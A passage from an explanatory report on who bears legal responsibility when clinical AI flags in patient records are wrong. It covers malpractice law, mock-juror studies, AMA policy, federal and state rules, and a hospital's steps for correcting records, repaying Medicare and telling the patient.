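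The standard of care in malpractice cases may be changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved a restatement of malpractice law that emphasizes reasonable care over customary practice. In a court that adopts it, evidence that colleagues also accept flags without checking would be a weaker defense.

Two decided cases concern developers, but neither settles what a developer owes a patient over a wrong flag. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), an Alabama wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient had suffered brain damage after surgery, allegedly because a confusing order screen led staff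 to check his oxygen less often than his surgeon intended. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the EHR developer because it should not have ended without a trial, but did not find the software defective.

### How mock jurors judge each choice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgments in the same way.

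Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
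| AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every case, but the share of people who sided with the patient was about 14 to 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding than when no AI was used. When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, that share was little or no lower than with no AI.

Both experiments suggest that clinicians have a legal reason to accept flags, which works against a hospital's efforts to get them to reject wrong ones. The effect could be smaller in court, because participants read short cases without opposing experts, a judge's instructions or a discussion with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. Neither experiment tested a case where the doctor could not see the basis for the advice.

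### Who should answer when the screen shows no reason

One position is that clinicians answer for the decision because they make it. A panelist quoted by Medical Economics told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also called for laws requiring developers to be transparent. The Federation of State Medical Boards similarly advised in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

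This is fairly convincing for the kidney flag, even if the screen shows only "possible stage 3 CKD". The doctor can look up the guideline and the test results in a few minutes, and accepting a diagnosis without doing so is careless whether or not the software gives a reason. It is less convincing for a deterioration score of 62 with no explanation. The nurse can examine the patient, and should answer for how well they do that, but can't find out whether the score used another patient's blood test. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a JAMA Health Forum article that calls physicians' position a "no-win" situation, because they have to rely on opaque tools but remain fully accountable for the result.

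Another view is that the hospital is responsible because it chose and configured the tool. The hospital has a large share of the blame if it left the developer's evidence passages off the screen to save space. If the developer never offered those passages, the hospital still chose to buy a tool that its staff couldn't check. US law supports part of this view. Hospitals generally have to pay for their employees' negligence, and many states also hold them directly liable for unsafe equipment or policies. But many doctors in US hospitals are not employees, which makes claims against the hospital harder.

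The third argument is that only the developer could have known about the defect. Nobody at the bedside could have found out that Tool B flags people because they visit the kidney clinic. But a hospital with a test system could have, so this argument is strongest for small hospitals and for faults that appear only across many sites.

Developers have several defenses in US courts. Judges disagree about whether software counts as a product under product liability law, which lets people sue over defective goods. Even if it does, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient. A contract can also place the final decision with the doctor, as in Alabama. These last two defenses depend on the doctor being able to judge the output, and FDA also expects exempt software to make that possible. It is doubtful that the doctor could do so if the developer gave no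 basis for the flag, but no US court seems to have ruled on this question for a flag in a patient record.

European law will be more favorable to patients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that developers put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

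### What the American Medical Association wants

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, adopted a policy on AI liability. According to Bettelheim, it calls for federal and state laws that would:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended;
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance;
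- make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

Two weeks earlier, the AMA had published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and the organizations using AI distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how it is developed and used. The brief also targets indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a developer's mistake.

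The AMA's position on required tools predates the 2026 policy. Nashville Medical News described an earlier policy under which whoever mandates the use of AI should bear all the liability, and developers must accept liability for failures of autonomous systems. A flag that a clinician reviews is not autonomous, so the 2026 policy matters more for the tools discussed here.

The AMA gives the example of an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. This example strongly supports protecting the doctor when the screen shows no basis for the recommendation and the chart offers no quick way to check it. It doesn't fit the kidney flag well, because the missing result was in the chart. Protection would also depend heavily on what "used as intended" means. If the instructions require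 doctors to confirm every flag, a doctor who clicks "accept" without looking has not used the tool as intended and would probably lose the protection. If the instructions don't mention confirmation, the same doctor might keep it.

Shielding physicians from liability could also leave an injured patient with nobody to sue if the developer relies on its license. The AMA's proposed insurance requirement would help only if the patient could also win a claim against the developer. The policy does not bind courts and cannot change whether physician sign-off shields hospitals from liability, although Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, writes that sign-off no longer does. Yesil is more convincing on the practical point that a hospital will have difficulty proving whose error it was if it can't show what data the software used and who acted on it.

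Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because many systems are opaque, which makes faults hard to identify. That is reasonable where the developer withholds information, but hospitals choose many of the settings themselves. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These positions cover who should monitor the software, but not who should compensate a patient.

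### The federal rule on discrimination

A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, already makes health care providers responsible for one type of error. It prohibits providers and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

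The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not. It includes the CKD flag because the eGFR calculation uses age and sex. Using age is not discrimination in itself, but a hospital whose software still applied the 2009 equation, which adjusts for race, would clearly need to fix it. HHS said the rule does not cover tools for billing and automated coding.

Checking an algorithm's inputs is not enough to find bias. One of Agyei's cases is an algorithm that predicted patients' health costs to decide who needed extra help. It did not use race, but it disadvantaged Black patients because less money had been spent caring for them than for equally sick white patients. Only comparing results between groups, as in an audit, would have revealed this.

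In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA objected that the rule creates new liability for physicians who rely on such tools. The risk of a penalty currently looks low. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints case by case and does not appear to have announced a penalty under this section. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without discriminatory intent, which is how an algorithm would usually discriminate. But the rule remains in force, and a later administration could enforce it more actively.

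### State laws on review and disclosure

Some states require a professional to review AI output or require providers to tell patients about it. Not all of these laws apply to a flag that only a clinician sees:

| Law | Main requirement | Does it cover a flag shown only to a clinician? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188, since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients they use it | Yes, if the AI recommends a diagnosis from the patient's record |
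| Texas HB 149, since January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the date of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | Probably |
| California AB 3030, since January 2025 | AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters need a notice, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | No |
| California SB 1120, since January 2025 | A physician or other qualified professional must make any decision to refuse coverage as medically unnecessary | No; it covers insurers' coverage decisions |
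| Illinois HB 1806, since August 2025 | A licensed professional must review and approve AI-generated treatment recommendations in therapy | Only in mental health care |

Texas requires the doctor to review the AI's work but doesn't require the developer to show the basis for it. A hospital there should get that basis from the developer by contract, since otherwise its doctors have to review something they can't check. Where no law requires disclosure, health leaders disagree about whether to tell patients that AI is used (Bruce, 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*). A patient who gets only a general notice that the hospital uses AI won't learn from it that a particular flag was wrong.

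### Clinicians' support when AI is wrong

Clinicians may have little help in dealing with errors. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but described limited legal, organizational and structural support for responding to uncertainty or errors. They also wanted to know how to act on the AI's output, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures.

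Eight clinicians in one country can't show how common the problem is, and the original interviews were about information needs rather than errors. But a hospital can easily investigate the complaint by asking staff whom they would call about a wrong flag. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposed meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of every patient whose care involved AI recommendations. In a hospital with thousands of flags, reviewing a sample and all cases of serious harm would be more realistic.

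### After an audit finds a wrong flag

Suppose an audit in December finds that the family doctor accepted the October kidney flag. Stage 3 CKD is now on the patient's problem list, in a referral letter and on a Medicare claim. The hospital group should name one person to follow the case until every step is complete. The table gives a suggested owner for each task, and the last column shows which deadlines are required by law.

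| Task | Owner | Deadline | Is the deadline law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the patient | Treating clinician | Same day | No fixed deadline, but delay could be negligent |
| Correct the record and notify those with copies | Treating clinician and records department | 5 working days | No |
| Answer a patient's request to correct the record | Records department | 60 days, with one extension of up to 30 | Yes, under HIPAA |
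| Repay traditional Medicare | Compliance officer | 60 days after identifying the overpayment, with a pause of up to 180 days to investigate related ones | Yes |
| Tell a Medicare Advantage insurer about a wrong code | Compliance officer | 5 working days | No, but the contract may set one |
| Delete the code and repay CMS | Medicare Advantage insurer | 60 days after identifying the overpayment | Yes |
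| Search for similar cases | Compliance officer and IT department | Begin within 5 working days | No, but the repayment deadline limits how long it can take |
| Notify the developer | Manager of the contract | 2 working days | No, but the contract may set one |
| Report a death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused | Patient safety officer | 10 working days after learning of it | Yes, for hospitals and similar facilities |
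| Tell the patient | Treating clinician, with the patient safety officer | As soon as the facts are clear enough to explain | In some states |

**Protecting the patient** comes before any discussion of fault. The doctor checks whether anyone stopped a drug, lowered a dose or cancelled a scan because of the diagnosis, and orders the missing urine albumin test. An auditor who works with coded names needs a quick way to have someone identify the patient. If the audit finds that staff rejected a correct flag, the patient may need to be examined the same day.

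Correcting the record means marking the diagnosis as an error, with a date, a reason and a signature, and removing it from the current problem list. The original note should stay, because deleting it would hide what other clinicians relied on and could look like destroying evidence if the patient sues. The records department then sends the correction to the specialist who received the referral letter and to any other hospital or exchange network with a copy. It should also check that the flagging tool no longer uses the wrong entry as evidence, or the tool may flag the patient again because of its own mistake.

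HIPAA gives patients the right to request a correction, but sets no deadline for fixing errors a hospital finds on its own. When a hospital accepts a request, it must make reasonable efforts to tell the people the patient names, and others who may rely on the wrong information. In Europe, the GDPR requires organizations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody asks. They normally have one month to answer a patient's request.

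**Repayment** depends on whether the diagnosis affected what Medicare paid. If it did, the 60-day deadline to repay starts when the hospital or insurer knows about the overpayment, as the False Claims Act broadly defines knowing. Keeping the money past the deadline can create liability under the same Act, even if the original claim was an honest mistake. The duty to repay goes back six years, so correcting only the latest bill may not be enough.

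**The search for similar cases** should depend on what caused the error. Here the tool ignored a later normal result, so the officer can look for every accepted CKD flag where the patient had an eGFR of 60 or more after the last result the flag cited. If a misfiled letter caused the error, the search should cover everything filed in the same batch. A misfiled letter may also be a privacy breach, and if so, the hospital generally has to notify the person the letter belongs to within 60 days of discovering the breach.

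The notice to the developer should include the software version, the time of the run and only the patient information needed to reproduce the fault. If the software is a medical device and may have contributed to a death, the hospital must report the death to both FDA and the manufacturer. It normally has to report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. These duties don't apply to exempt decision-support software or to doctors' offices, but any user can report a problem to FDA voluntarily.

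**Telling the patient** about an error that affected their care is an ethical duty for US physicians, and accreditation standards also call for hospitals to explain unexpected outcomes. No general federal law requires disclosure. Pennsylvania requires written disclosure within seven days when a serious event has harmed a patient. The doctor of the man with the kidney flag should explain the error to him even if it did no harm, because the man may be avoiding drugs or telling other doctors that he has kidney disease. A hospital can reasonably decide not to contact a patient about a wrong flag that staff rejected and that changed nothing.

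Experience at the University of Michigan suggests that a hospital can be open about errors without the surge in lawsuits that hospitals sometimes fear. After the university began disclosing errors and offering compensation, new malpractice claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, as Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010. Disclosure may not have caused the drop, because the study compared the periods before and after the change, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.
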